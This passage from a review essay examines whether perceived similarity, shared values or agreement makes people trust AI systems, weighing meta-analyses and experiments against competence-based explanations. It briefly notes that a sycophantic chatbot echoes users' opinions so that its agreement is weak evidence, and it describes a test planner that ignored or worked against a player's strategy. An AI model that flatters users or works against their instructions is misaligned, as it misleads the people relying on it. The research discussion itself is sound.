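| Closeness | 0.24 | 0.65 |

Feeling that a partner was the same kind of person was associated mainly with closeness, while feeling that the partner saw the pictures the same way was associated mainly with trust in the partner's judgement. The study is correlational, and the participants were talking to people rather than AI. If the pattern also holds for AI, the woman would trust a chatbot's advice more if it interpreted her illness as she does than if it shared her temperament.

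The three theories overlap. *Attitude similarity and attraction* describes a sequence that runs from shared attitudes to confirmation of one's own views, pleasant feeling, trust and finally liking. This combines Byrne's explanation with something close to shared reality. But the theories' predictions can differ. Suppose the chatbot has the woman's dry sense of humour. Similarity-attraction predicts that she will trust it more, while salient value similarity does not, because humour has no bearing on her return to work. Now suppose the chatbot shares her priority of health over a quick return but, unlike her, treats each bad week as a setback on the way to recovery. Salient value similarity then predicts trust, while shared reality theory predicts doubt.

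### Carrying the idea over to machines

Researchers began applying similarity-attraction to computers in the 1990s. In *Can Computer Personalities Be Human Personalities?*, Nass, Moon and colleagues (1995) tested whether people prefer a computer with a personality like their own. They gave 48 participants computers that came across as either dominant or submissive. They found that a few cues were enough to create these personalities, and that participants responded to them as they would to similar personalities in people.

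Clifford Nass and Kwan Min Lee then tested the same idea with synthetic speech in 2000. Introverted and extroverted participants listened to book reviews on a shopping website, read by a computer voice that sounded either introverted or extroverted. *Exploring the Interplay Between Voice, Personality, and Gender in Human-Agent Interactions* (2026) reports that they found people were drawn to a voice with a personality like theirs, even though personality was irrelevant to what it was saying. It also describes a 2019 study by Braun and colleagues, in which drivers liked and trusted a car's speech assistant more if its personality matched theirs and less if it did not.

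Defenders of the view can argue that all three theories concern what the user perceives. This would answer the objection that a computer voice has no personality to match and a chatbot may have no values to share. The woman's trust can grow because the chatbot seems to care about her health, whether or not it does.

An experiment by Verberne, Ham and Midden, in *Trusting a Virtual Driver That Looks, Acts, and Thinks Like You*, supports this reply. They put 111 people in a driving simulator with a virtual agent as their driver. For some participants, the agent had a face similar to their own, mimicked their behaviour and shared their goals. For others, it did none of these. People trusted the similar agent more before the ride, and a statistical analysis attributed this difference to how similar they felt the agent was to them. They still trusted it more after experiencing its driving. Because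 the three kinds of similarity were combined, the experiment did not test whether shared goals alone would have been enough.

The reply lets the theories explain trust, but it gives up part of the argument that such trust is reasonable. That argument assumes that someone who shares the user's values will choose as she would when she cannot check. For this to be true of a machine, something in the machine itself, not just her impression of it, has to guide its choices as values guide a person's. This need not involve consciousness or feeling, and a stable tendency produced by training could be enough. The 2019 model for software agents avoids the problem by assuming that every agent's values are explicitly programmed and guide its actions. The woman cannot assume this about a chatbot just because it gave a sympathetic reply. Similarly, a driver may trust an agent because its face resembles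 theirs, but the resemblance is no evidence of how it will behave at a junction.

Some kinds of similarity are more informative than facial resemblance. Sangseok You and Lionel Robert (2018) randomly assigned 200 online participants to one of eight conditions with a robot co-worker. The conditions varied how similar the robot was to the participant outwardly and whether it had the same work style. In *Robots with personality seem more trustworthy* (2018), a news release from UMSI, his school at the University of Michigan, Robert reported that making the robots more human in appearance and perceived personality increased participants' trust in them.

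Work style is close to approach alignment. Unlike appearance, it gives a co-worker some idea of what the robot will do unsupervised. The argument from shared values would therefore support trust based on work style, but not the trust these participants seem to have based on appearance. The participants also answered online and did not work beside the robot or suffer from its mistakes.

Results for personality are less consistent. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Esterwood, Essenmacher and colleagues, 2021), a meta-analysis of research on matching robots' personalities to people's, describes some studies that assumed opposites attract and one that found the preference depended partly on the task. This inconsistency is a problem for similarity-attraction as a general rule about machines, but less so for salient value similarity, which gives no particular reason to expect an extrovert to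 trust an extroverted robot.

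## The views that competence or useful difference matters more

The mixed results on robot personality may mean that people care less about whether a machine resembles them than whether it works. According to the competence view, people treat AI as a tool and trust it when it does the job, and similarity matters only when they cannot judge the result. Supporters of useful difference accept that people may trust an AI that thinks as they do, but argue that people would gain more from one that thinks differently, because it would be less likely to repeat their mistakes.

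### The case for competence

Defenders of the competence view can reply that the woman planning her return to work can check much of what the chatbot tells her, whereas the argument for relying on shared values starts from what she cannot check. If the chatbot tells her that her sick pay will continue while she works part-time, she can look it up in her contract. After a few dozen such checks, she will know how often it is right, which is direct evidence of whether she can rely on its answers, while its apparent concern for her health is indirect evidence at best.

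Some users base their trust on competence. Bouyzourn and Birch (2025), in *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, interviewed a computer science student who trusted ChatGPT to find faults in code because "either it gets it right or I still have the bug". That test didn't depend on whether ChatGPT thought about code as he did. He would not use it for anything important to his life, where a mistake would presumably be harder to spot and do him more harm.

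Soldiers have also judged robots by how well they perform. Hancock, Billings and colleagues (2011), in *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, describe a bomb disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon and treated it almost as a comrade, giving it promotions and medals for its good work. By contrast, a combat support robot called SWORD was fully operational in Iraq, but soldiers never used it in the field because technical faults had made it move unexpectedly.

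Nobody denies that competence affects trust. The moderate version of this view is that competence affects trust more than similarity does, and the stronger version is that similarity has no effect once people can judge the results for themselves. The experiment by Twyman and colleagues counts against the stronger version, at least for human advisers, because students put more trust in an adviser who shared their values even when they had seen how accurate each adviser was.

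### What the meta-analyses found

Decades of research seem to support the moderate version. Hancock and colleagues pooled studies of trust in robots published between 1996 and 2010. Trust correlated at 0.34 with the robot's performance, including its reliability and rate of false alarms, but at only 0.03 with its other attributes, such as its personality or how human it seemed. The correlation was 0.09 for characteristics of the person and 0.11 for the environment, which included the task and the team.

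Their separate analysis of experiments showed a smaller gap. Performance changed trust by 0.71 standard deviations and other attributes changed it by 0.47, equivalent to correlations of roughly 0.33 and 0.23. The performance figure came from only two studies, and the attributes figure came from eight. A robot's personality and appearance may therefore matter more than the correlation of 0.03 suggests.

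Later reviews also found that trust depends on more than performance. Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021) updated the earlier analysis in *Evolving Trust in Robots* and found that some human and contextual factors significantly influenced trust, as did some features of the robot. Kaplan, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, examined 65 articles and found that reliability and human-likeness both predicted trust, as did some factors unrelated to how well an AI performs. In their review, Bach and colleagues cite a study in which people trusted a virtual agent more when its voice was lower.

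Peter Hancock, who worked on all three meta-analyses, presented the results for AI to the US National Academies. In his slides, *Trust in AI* (Hancock, 2021), he said reliability was still "critical" but the research was "threadbare". He also warned that his team's model could be used to increase trust even in malevolent systems. That would be much harder if trust depended only on how well a system served its users.

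*Three Essays on Trust in Artificial Intelligence in the Organizational Context* (Yu, 2025) reports a larger meta-analysis of 120 studies published up to April 2023. The table shows some of the correlations with trust, which Yu corrected for measurement error.

| Factor | Number of studies | Correlation with trust |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived ability | 8 | 0.70 |
| Similarity between person and AI | 4 | 0.46 (not significant) |
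| Human-likeness | 27 | 0.32 |
| Perceived benevolence | 6 | 0.27 |
| Transparency | 66 | 0.26 |
| Performance | 68 | 0.24 |
| Perceived integrity | 12 | 0.20 |

Perceived ability has the highest correlation with trust in the table and performance has nearly the lowest, although the two sound alike. Perceived ability is the user's belief that the AI is capable. Yu's performance category includes accuracy and system quality as well as users' ratings of how useful the AI is. The correlation between performance and trust was 0.36 in correlational studies but only 0.15 in experiments. One likely reason is that people who already trust an AI also rate it as more useful, which would raise the correlation in surveys. Another is that some experiments may have compared systems that differed little in performance.

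The correlation of 0.70 also has a weakness, since questionnaires on ability can overlap with those on trust, as some measures of alignment do. Even so, the figures suggest that trust depends more on whether an AI seems competent than on whether it is. Similarity could therefore still matter within the competence view, because a user may take an AI's agreement as evidence of its competence.

People who trust an AI more can also perform worse with its help. In four results from two articles, Yu found a correlation of −0.38 between people's trust in an AI and their own performance on the task. In one of the articles, people designed nutritious meals with an AI's help, and those who trusted it more relied more on its incorrect predictions. Four results are too few to support a general rule, but they fit poorly with the idea that people simply trust AI when it works.

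### What predicts trust in chatbots

Most of this research predates the widespread use of chatbots like ChatGPT. More recently, Bouyzourn and Birch surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of whom studied computer science. The students rated ChatGPT on seven qualities and said how much they trusted it overall. Perceived expertise correlated most strongly with trust, at 0.55. Transparency, ease of use and low ethical risk each correlated with trust at about 0.44, predictability at 0.29 and reputation at 0.23. The correlation for human-likeness was 0.14, which is not statistically significant in a sample of this size.

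When Bouyzourn and Birch considered all seven qualities together, only expertise and ethical risk were significant predictors of trust, with coefficients of 0.34 and 0.19. The coefficient for human-likeness was almost zero. One languages student said that ChatGPT's attempts to seem human made her distrust it: "I feel like I'm being tricked." These results fit the competence view better than Yu's do. But computer science students may be unusually inclined to treat a chatbot as a tool, and other users may want different things from it.

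The survey also gives some reason to doubt that students' trust closely followed ChatGPT's performance. Of eleven tasks, they trusted it least to supply references, a known weakness, rating it 2.2 out of 5 on average. Yet trust in its references was the best predictor of overall trust, with a correlation of 0.31. Bouyzourn and Birch suggest that students may mistake confident output for accurate output. A simpler explanation is that students who believe ChatGPT's references are likely to be trusting in general, because wary students would doubt the references first.

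Frequent users gave ChatGPT an average trust rating of 3.4 out of 5, compared with 2.9 for infrequent users. Seeing it succeed may have increased their trust, as the competence view predicts, but people who already trusted it may also have used it more. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it slightly less than those who did not.

### Did these studies measure perceived alignment?

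None of the seven qualities in the Edinburgh survey is perceived alignment, so students had no way to report that ChatGPT approached an essay as they would. The closest is ethical risk, which covers whether ChatGPT behaves ethically, but a chatbot can respect privacy and avoid bias without sharing a user's goals or approach. If students rated ChatGPT as more expert partly because it seemed to think as they did, the analysis would have attributed the whole effect to expertise.

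The meta-analyses have the same gap. Hancock and colleagues searched for studies of shared mental models, meaning a common understanding of a task and how to carry it out, but listed the topic among those with too little research. Yu found 592 eligible results, but only four studies, with 888 participants in total, measured similarity between person and AI. Their average correlation was 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.32 to 1.25. The interval extends beyond 1, the highest possible correlation, mainly because there were so few studies and their results varied so much.

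Similarity also meant quite different things in these studies, including similar voices, a shared strategy and how well the AI matched the user's sense of self. A shared strategy is a form of alignment in approach, but a similar voice doesn't involve alignment in goals, approach or perspective.

Better evidence for the competence view comes from two factors that resemble perceived alignment. Benevolence is the belief that an AI wants to do good for the user, which is close to goal alignment. Yu defines integrity as the belief that an AI follows principles the user finds acceptable, which is close to value similarity. Benevolence had a correlation of 0.27 with trust and integrity 0.20, far below the 0.70 for ability. But researchers often measure an AI's integrity by asking users whether it is truthful, and users can find an AI truthful without sharing its priorities. None of these factors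 covers whether the AI works as the user would or sees the situation as they do.

The research therefore shows that competence matters to trust, but it cannot show that competence matters more than perceived alignment. Everett, Claessens and colleagues conclude in a review that trust in AI is about both morality and performance. Song and Hu (2026), in *The dynamics of human trust in AI*, similarly propose measuring instrumental trust and value trust separately. A questionnaire like theirs could show whether competence mainly increases instrumental trust and perceived alignment mainly increases value trust.

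The assumption that people treat AI as a tool may also become less accurate. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, analysed 287 results from more than 119,000 people because they saw AI becoming an agent that can make some decisions by itself. They studied acceptance of AI rather than trust in it. But if the woman lets an AI agent negotiate her hours with her manager, she has fewer chances to check each step than with a chatbot that only answers her questions, so the agent's goals would matter as well as its competence.

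### The case for useful difference

Suppose the chatbot plans the woman's return to work exactly as she would, starting from her worst days. Neither notices that her employer allows only three months of reduced hours. A chatbot that worked backwards from the employer's timetable, an approach she dislikes, would have found that limit immediately. Her agreement with the first chatbot is weak evidence that the plan is sound, because both made the same mistake for the same reason.

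If two judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time and always make the same errors, they will always agree, but their shared answer will still be right only 70% of the time. Someone who has heard one judge learns nothing from hearing the other.

Now suppose their errors are independent, so that one judge's mistake makes the other's no more or less likely. Both are right on 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of questions and both are wrong on 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. With only two possible answers, two wrong judges must give the same answer, so the judges agree on 49% + 9% = 58% of questions. When they agree, they are right about 84% of the time (0.49/0.58).

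The table also includes a case where the judges' errors partly overlap, with a correlation of 0.5, and one where the judges never make the same error.

| How the judges' errors are related | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| They always coincide | 100% | 70% |
| They partly overlap (correlation 0.5) | 79% | 75% |
| They are independent | 58% | 84% |
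| They never coincide | 40% | 100% |

Agreement is therefore most informative when it is least common. With partial overlap, agreement raises the chance of being right by only 5 percentage points instead of 14. If the woman tells a sycophantic chatbot her opinion before asking her question, their errors may no longer be independent, and its agreement will be weaker evidence than she thinks.

Difference alone doesn't produce more right answers, however. The independent judges disagree on 42% of questions, and each is right on half of those. Someone who follows the shared answer when they agree and picks a judge at random when they don't will be right on 49% + 21% = 70% of questions, the same as if they had followed either judge throughout. Disagreement does help, by showing which answers need checking. If checking settled three-quarters of the disagreements correctly, the total would rise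 to just over 80%, and if it settled all of them correctly, to 91%.

The judges in this example are equally good, whereas a chatbot may be far better than the woman at answering questions about employment rules. Suppose it is right 90% of the time, she is right 70% of the time and their errors are independent. She would do best to follow its answers unless she could identify the 7% of questions on which she is right and it is wrong. Most of the benefit would come from the chatbot's competence, although her disagreement would still be a useful warning, because the chatbot is right on about 95% of the questions on which they agree and 79% of those on which they disagree.

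The argument supports differences in approach and perspective much better than differences in goals. A chatbot that used a different method to protect the woman's job might catch her mistakes, but one that tried to get her to resign would be working toward a different outcome. Even with a different method, the chatbot could make the same mistake as her if both relied on the same outdated guide to sick pay.

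The argument is also about what would help people, which may not be what they trust. Shared reality theory predicts that the woman will become more confident when someone who sees things the same way agrees with her, but the two-judges calculation suggests that such agreement is often weaker evidence. Both could be correct. Some people may prefer an adviser who shares their reasons but not their decisions, though that depends on the task.

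### Hybrid cognitive alignment

Settling a disagreement between a person and an AI takes time and some idea of which of them is likely to be right. Lu and Yan (2026), in *Syncing Minds and Machines*, offer a theory of how people and AI learn to do this in organizations. They argue that people and AI represent the world in different but complementary ways, which can help them perform better together but also makes it harder to coordinate. Their solution is "hybrid cognitive alignment", a working compatibility that lets each side anticipate and adapt to the other.

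In Stevens Institute of Technology's *For Humans and AI to Work Well together* (2026), a news release from her university, Bei Yan describes this kind of alignment as the gradual development of shared expectations. These cover what the AI is for, how people should use it and when human judgement should take precedence. This is different from perceived alignment, and it does not require the person and the AI to think alike. The woman and her chatbot could develop these expectations even if they planned in opposite ways. For instance, she might learn to let it check deadlines and rules but rely on her own judgement about how many hours she can manage.

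Yan gives medical scans as an example. An AI that has learned from millions of images may spot a cancer that a doctor would miss, but the doctor knows the patient's history and response to medication, which the AI does not. If the doctor does not know when to overrule the AI, this difference in knowledge may lead the doctor to trust its output too much or waste time correcting it.

Companies often try to solve the problem by dividing the work between people and AI in advance. Yan argues that this works only while tasks stay stable and predictable. High-speed trading algorithms, for example, follow preset rules that may not suit a sudden market fall or a major policy change. She therefore expects good coordination to develop through use, as people learn how the AI behaves and adjust how much they trust it.

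The path to coordination also depends on the kind of AI. Lu and Yan distinguish four types and pair each with its own form of alignment:

| Type of AI | Form of alignment |
|---|---|
| Tool-like | Instrumental |
| Assistant-like | Contextualized |
| Rigid-teammate-like | Prescribed |
| Teammate-like | Reciprocal |

This lets the theory include the competence view, since some AI functions like a tool. It also implies that a user may need a different relationship with a calculator than with a chatbot that responds to her and changes its approach.

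The theory is plausible, and research on perfume makers describes a similar difficulty. *Organizing across cognitive asymmetry in human–AI collaboration* reports that perfumers rely on tacit knowledge gained through their senses, whereas generative AI relies on written knowledge. The two therefore represent the problem differently, which complicates their work together. A perfumer who knows that a scent is wrong but can't explain why will struggle to correct the AI, even if its ideas are useful.

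But Lu and Yan have not tested their theory. To test it, researchers would have to measure people's expectations of the AI before seeing how well the partnership performed. Otherwise, they could call every successful partnership well aligned and every failed one badly aligned, and no result would count against the theory.

### Where the predictions differ

The competence view predicts that perceived alignment will matter less as people learn how accurate an AI is. Suppose researchers give people two equally accurate chatbots, one of which works as they do, and show them the right answer after every question. Any extra trust in the similar chatbot should fade as the evidence accumulates if the competence view is correct, but some should remain if similarity builds trust in its own right. The competence view also predicts that similarity will affect trust more on questions people cannot check,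 such as whether the woman should return to work at all, than on questions they can, such as those about sick pay.

Researchers would have to control the chatbots' accuracy in such an experiment. Adjusting statistically for perceived competence would not be enough, because if similarity makes a chatbot seem more competent, the adjustment would remove part of the effect they want to measure.

The useful-difference view predicts that people will make fewer mistakes with an AI whose errors differ from their own than with an equally accurate one that shares their errors, provided they have some way of resolving disagreements. It also predicts that they will be more likely to accept a wrong answer from the similar AI when it is a mistake they tend to make themselves. Measures of appropriate reliance would show these differences, but trust ratings might not, and might even favour the similar AI.

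On Lu and Yan's account, an impression of similarity could increase trust in the first conversation, but the benefits of difference should grow as people learn when to follow the AI and when to overrule it. A half-hour experiment might therefore show that people like a similar AI but end before most of the benefits of a different one appear.

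## Whether perceived agreement causes trust

Several studies have found that people who feel an AI thinks as they do also trust it more. This correlation could arise because the feeling causes trust, because trust causes the feeling, or because something else causes both. If similarity builds trust by itself, a company could win people's trust for a poor chatbot by making it imitate them. Imitation would achieve little if good answers are what lead people both to trust a chatbot and to feel that it thinks as they do.

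### Four explanations for the correlation

Suppose the woman planning her return to work says that her chatbot sees things as she does and that she trusts it. At least four processes could have led her to give both answers:

1. Similarity causes trust. She noticed that the chatbot planned from her worst days, as she would, and trusted it more for that reason.
2. Trust or liking makes the AI seem similar. The chatbot had helped her with a difficult letter the month before, so she already liked it and assumed that it thought as she did.
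3. Good output causes both. The plan was clear and sensible, and she gave the chatbot high marks for everything.
4. She reads agreement as a sign of accuracy. She was fairly sure that her sick pay would continue while she worked part-time. The chatbot gave the same answer, so she concluded that it knew the rules.

More than one of these may apply. If she takes agreement as a sign of accuracy, similarity is also causing her trust, but that trust depends on how often she believes the chatbot is right. It should fade if she learns the chatbot's record from another source.

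Existing attitudes to AI probably account for some of the correlation. Liu and Moore (2025) found that people's trust in automated decisions depended partly on how positive they were about AI in general. People who like AI may rate a chatbot higher on both trust and similarity than people who dislike it, whatever the chatbot does. But trust also depended on how well the moral context of the AI's use fitted people's political and moral beliefs.

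A small experiment shows how good output could raise ratings of both trust and alignment. In *Constraints-of-Thought* (2025), 18 people described a strategy for the board game Risk to a planning system. One version of the system followed the strategy, one ignored it and one worked against it. Ratings of trust, alignment, transparency and usability all differed sharply between versions. A planner that ignores instructions is both misaligned and a bad tool, so the players may have distrusted it simply because it did not work.

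### How much agreement says about accuracy

A user can reasonably trust an AI more because it agrees with her. Suppose she answers two-option questions and is right 70% of the time. The AI is either strong, and right 90% of the time, or mediocre, and right 60% of the time. At first she thinks the two equally likely, and the AI's errors are independent of hers.

She and a strong AI agree when both are right (0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63) or both are wrong (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03), which makes 66% of questions. With a mediocre AI, the figure is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54%. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, then gives the chance that the AI is strong after one agreement:

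0.5 × 0.66 / (0.5 × 0.66 + 0.5 × 0.54) = 55%

After one disagreement, the chance is 0.34 / (0.34 + 0.46) = 42.5%. Disagreement changes her opinion more because she expects less of it.

These changes depend on how good she is at the questions herself:

| How often the user is right | Chance that the AI is strong after it agrees | Chance after it disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 55% | 42.5% |
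| 90% | 59% | 30% |
| 100% | 60% | 20% |

A user who is right half the time learns nothing about an AI's quality from whether it agrees with her, because strong and mediocre AIs both agree with her on half the questions. A user who is always right learns as much as someone who looks up the answer. The bottom row also describes the beliefs of a user who is right 70% of the time but never doubts herself. One disagreement makes her 80% sure that the AI is mediocre, when it should make her only 57.5% sure.

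Even a user who reasons correctly is slow to learn from agreement whether an AI is strong. If the AI agrees with her on seven questions out of ten, the chance that it is strong rises from 50% to only 62%. If it agrees on all ten, the chance rises to 88%, but only if its errors are independent of hers, and a sycophantic chatbot's errors may not be.

### Whether people use agreement in this way

Pescetelli and Yeung (2018), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, tested how people judge advisers when they aren't told the right answers. Participants saw two boxes of dots for 160 milliseconds, decided which held more, and said how sure they were. They then heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, each represented by a photograph and a recorded voice, and could revise their answer. The software adjusted the difficulty to keep each person right about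 70% of the time.

In one experiment with 46 people, the advisers' errors were independent of the participants' errors. Half the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the other half got no feedback on individual answers. Even without the tone, participants moved further towards the opinions of advisers who were right 80% of the time than towards those of advisers who were right 60% of the time. They could have used agreement to tell which advisers were better, since the better advisers would agree with them on about 62% of trials and the worse ones on about 54%.

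Another experiment, also with 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant only 60% of the time, because it disagreed mostly when the participant was wrong. Another was right only 60% of the time but agreed 80% of the time. It agreed with 83% of the participant's wrong answers and 79% of the right ones, so its agreement should have made people slightly less confident in their answers. A third adviser was high on both measures, and a fourth was low on both.

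The table shows how strongly agreement and accuracy affected participants. The figures are generalized eta squared, a measure of how much of the variation in the results each factor explains.

| | Effect of agreement | Effect of accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trust ratings, no feedback | 0.18 | Not significant |
| Trust ratings, with feedback | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Influence on answers, no feedback | 0.06 | 0.02 |
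| Influence on answers, with feedback | 0.01 | 0.06 |

Without feedback, people gave higher trust ratings to advisers who agreed with them and did not distinguish between accurate and inaccurate ones. We would expect this if they took agreement as a sign of accuracy. With feedback, accuracy affected trust most, but agreement still had some effect. Perhaps people value agreement for its own sake, or could not keep track of four advisers' records from a series of tones.

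Accuracy had a small effect on people's answers even without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung's explanation is that people are usually surer of their right answers than their wrong ones, so they can learn something by giving more weight to agreement on answers they are sure of. If a chatbot contradicted the woman about how long she had been off work, she would learn more about its reliability than if it contradicted her about a pension rule she half remembered.

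These advisers imitated people, but Jones and colleagues used a language model, and two of their experiments happened to make agreement uninformative. In the first four conversations, each participant had initially answered two questions correctly and two incorrectly. The AI agreed with the participant on two and disagreed on two, whether it was always right or always wrong. On a fifth question, it argued against the participant's answer. Among people who had received no feedback, it persuaded 90% if it had always been right and 89% if it had always been wrong. With feedback, the figures were 95% and 61%.

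That fits the calculation for a user who is right half the time. But Jones and colleagues never varied how often the AI agreed, so it does not show that people would have used agreement if it had been informative. People also may not reason about AI advice as Bayes' rule requires. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which an AI recommended either "Over 21" or "Under 21", suggests that people may not treat advice from an opaque algorithm as evidence whose strength they know.

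### An early attempt to vary shared values

Researchers can rule out some of the explanations by setting how similar the AI is to each person. Mehrotra, Jonker and Tielman tried this in *More Similar Values, More Trust?* (2021). They had 89 people, aged 22 to 32, complete a questionnaire on ten values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. They then made five software agents for each person. The first promoted the person's two most important values, the second promoted the next two, and so on down to the two least important.

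The agents advised participants on entering a building to rescue a hostage. Every agent reported traces of gunpowder and recommended protective gear, then added remarks that expressed its two values. If a participant cared most about security and self-direction, the agent designed to be most similar told them to hand the kidnapper to the police but let them choose their own equipment. After hearing from each agent, participants rated how similar its values were to theirs and how much they trusted it.

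Felt similarity and trust had a rank correlation of 0.46, a measure of how consistently the two ratings rose and fell together. In a separate regression, similarity accounted for about 31% of the variation in trust (r² = 0.308). Participants chose one agent to take into the building, and more than 72% chose the one they had rated highest for both similarity and trust.

However, the attempt to control similarity failed. Participants felt more similar to the agent built from their third and fourth values than to the one built from their top two. They may have cared about all four values almost equally, or may not have recognized the values in the agents' remarks. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore set aside the five levels of similarity and analysed only how similar participants felt to each agent.

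This made the result correlational, so all four explanations remain possible. Good output is especially plausible, because an agent that promoted security may have given better advice for a hostage rescue than one that promoted pleasure or excitement, whatever the participant's own values. When 55 participants explained their choice of agent, some mentioned shared values, but others said that its advice was more balanced.

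### Giving an AI opinions at random

Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) provide much stronger evidence in *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*. They recruited a representative sample of 1,000 people in the UK and measured how extroverted each person was and what they thought about one of five topics, including higher taxes for the rich, quotas for women in leadership and the value of space exploration. Each person then discussed the topic with OpenAI's GPT-5 for three to five minutes. The researchers gave GPT-5 instructions, hidden from the participant, to argue for or against the proposal and to behave like an extrovert or an introvert. They chose the position and the personality at random.

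People trusted the AI more when it shared their opinion. Trust rose by 0.218 standard deviations for each standard deviation of closer agreement. The equivalent figure for shared personality was −0.069. People also rated an AI that shared their opinion as more competent, warmer and more satisfying to talk to.

The effect on trust is real but modest. The participant's opinion, the AI's stance and the match between them together accounted for about 5% of the differences in trust. The next table, calculated from the published regression results, shows the effect on trust for people moderately in favour of a proposal or moderately against it (one point either side of neutral on a scale from −2 to 2). It also shows how far their opinions moved towards the AI's side.

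| Person's opinion | AI's stance | Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | Movement towards the AI's side |
|---|---|---|---|
| In favour | In favour | 3.66 | 0.00 |
| In favour | Against | 3.18 | 0.32 |
| Against | In favour | 3.08 | 0.38 |
| Against | Against | 3.67 | 0.11 |

One of the paper's confidence intervals for perceived competence appears to contain a misprint. The standardized effect of shared opinion on perceived competence is 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.13 to 0.26. An interval for this kind of estimate should be roughly symmetrical around it, but 0.19 is far from the middle of that range. If the minus sign is a mistake, the interval runs from 0.13 to 0.26, which fits the estimate and excludes zero. Two intervals for opinion change have similar sign errors.

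The AI's side was assigned at random, so people's existing trust in AI cannot explain why they trusted it more when it agreed with them. Agreement caused the extra trust, but the experiment does not show how. People may have trusted the AI because it seemed like them, because they took agreement as a sign of good judgement, or because arguments for their own side sounded better. Eder and colleagues found that an AI that shared people's opinions also seemed more similar to them, but they did not test whether this perceived similarity produced the trust. Even a statistical test would have been inconclusive, since trusting the AI might have led people to rate it as more similar.

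The experiment also does not show whether agreement increased trust or disagreement reduced it. Every participant talked to an AI that took a side, and anyone who was assigned one that disagreed with them had to argue with it for at least three minutes. An AI that presented both sides would have provided a baseline.

The personality results suggest that not every resemblance builds trust. Introverts and extroverts trusted the extroverted AI about equally, but introverts trusted the introverted AI less than extroverts did. Eder and colleagues suggest that introverts may have found it hard to keep a conversation going with a reserved partner. Participants did take slightly fewer turns with the introverted AI, 5.7 on average compared with 6.3 with the extroverted AI.

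Some participants may not have noticed the AI's personality. In a check using 50 simulated conversations, GPT-5 correctly identified the personality in 47 and the opinion in all 50. Participants rated the extroverted AI as noticeably warmer, so at least some of them noticed the difference.

### Seeming persuasive and changing minds

People in the same experiment also found an AI more persuasive when it agreed with them, but their opinions moved further when it disagreed. They rated whether it was convincing and argued compellingly, and an argument for something people already believe can easily seem compelling without changing their opinions. If the woman already wants to start with six-hour days, a chatbot that argues well for them will impress her but won't change her plan.

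An AI that agrees with people has less room to change their views, but Eder and colleagues doubt that this explains the gap, because only 3% of participants were already at the end of the scale. They suggest that AI may be unusually persuasive when it disagrees with people.

Regression toward the mean could also explain much of it. Some people who score above neutral on a short questionnaire do so partly by chance, and they tend to score closer to neutral when they take it again. This drift would look like persuasion by an AI that disagreed with them and would hide the influence of one that agreed. Suppose people in favour of a proposal would have drifted 0.16 points towards neutral without talking to any AI. The AI that agreed with them would then have left them 0.16 points above where they would otherwise have ended up, and the AI that disagreed would have left them 0.16 points below, so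 both would have had the same amount of influence. Separating drift from influence would require a group that answered the questions twice without talking to an AI.

The experiment does show that trust ratings are a poor predictor of how much a single conversation will change someone's opinion. People who opposed a proposal gave the AI that argued for it the lowest trust ratings in the table, yet their opinions moved furthest towards the proposal.

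### Shared values without any advice

Participants in the GPT-5 conversations could judge the AI's arguments as well as its opinions. In *Differences in Value Alignment Effects Between Human-AI Interaction and Interpersonal Interaction*, Li and Xu (2025) removed the arguments in one of two experiments with young adults in China. They also compared AI partners with human ones.

Their first experiment, with 145 people, did include opinions. Participants read statements on social issues from two AIs or two people, one conservative and one open to change, and said which was closer to their own views. They then imagined dilemmas in finance, healthcare and human resources. For each dilemma, they rated how willing they would be to ask each AI or person for advice and chose whose advice they would rather follow. They preferred the one closer to their views, about as strongly for AIs as for people.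 Because participants judged the similarity themselves, this result could partly reflect which statements they liked.

In the second experiment, Li and Xu controlled how similar the partners' values were to each participant's. After 116 people completed a values questionnaire, each saw two charts, one comparing their ten values with those of a closely matched partner and the other with those of a poorly matched partner. Half the participants believed that both partners were AIs, and half believed that both were human.

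Participants again preferred the closely matched partner. Cohen's d, the effect size in standard deviations, was 0.92 for seeking advice from an AI and 1.63 for following it, compared with 1.00 and 1.60 for human partners. The partners had not yet said anything, so good output and a record of agreement cannot explain the preference. Earlier liking can't either, because participants knew nothing else about the partners.

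These effects are far larger than those in the GPT-5 experiment, and the design probably exaggerated them. Participants compared two partners side by side with only the charts to go on. Someone who has seen an AI give a foolish answer may care much less about a chart of its values. Many participants could also have guessed what the researchers expected, and they reported what they would do in imagined situations, where bad advice could not harm them.

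The second experiment included questions of fact as well as questions of value. On questions of value, shared values made less difference with AIs than with people, but on questions of fact their effect did not differ significantly between the two. The evidence for this contrast is stronger for following advice (p = 0.006) than for seeking it (p = 0.053). Li and Xu suggest that a question of value reminds people that an AI has no real values, whereas a question of fact lets them treat it like a person without thinking about it. The experiment did not measure what participants were thinking about.

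The preference is harder to justify on questions of fact than on questions of value. Like the students in London who trusted like-minded advisers on the risks of scuba diving, these participants may have taken shared values as a sign of knowledge, or they may simply have preferred a partner who resembled them.

### An experiment that could separate the explanations

The existing experiments show that agreement on opinions can cause trust and that a display of shared values can make people more willing to take advice. To find out why, researchers would need to vary several things that usually go together. They could do this with chatbots that answer factual questions, changing one thing at a time:

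| Explanation | What researchers would vary | What the explanation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity causes trust | Whether the chatbot uses the user's method, with identical answers | Users trust the one with the matching method more, even when they know that both are equally accurate |
| Trust or liking makes the AI seem similar | The chatbot's reputation, before users read identical conversations | Users find the one with the better reputation more similar to them |
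| Good output causes both | The quality of the answers, with the same method | Better answers raise ratings of both trust and similarity |
| Users read agreement as a sign of accuracy | How often the chatbot agrees, with the same accuracy | Agreement raises trust most among users who think they are usually right, and the effect fades with feedback |

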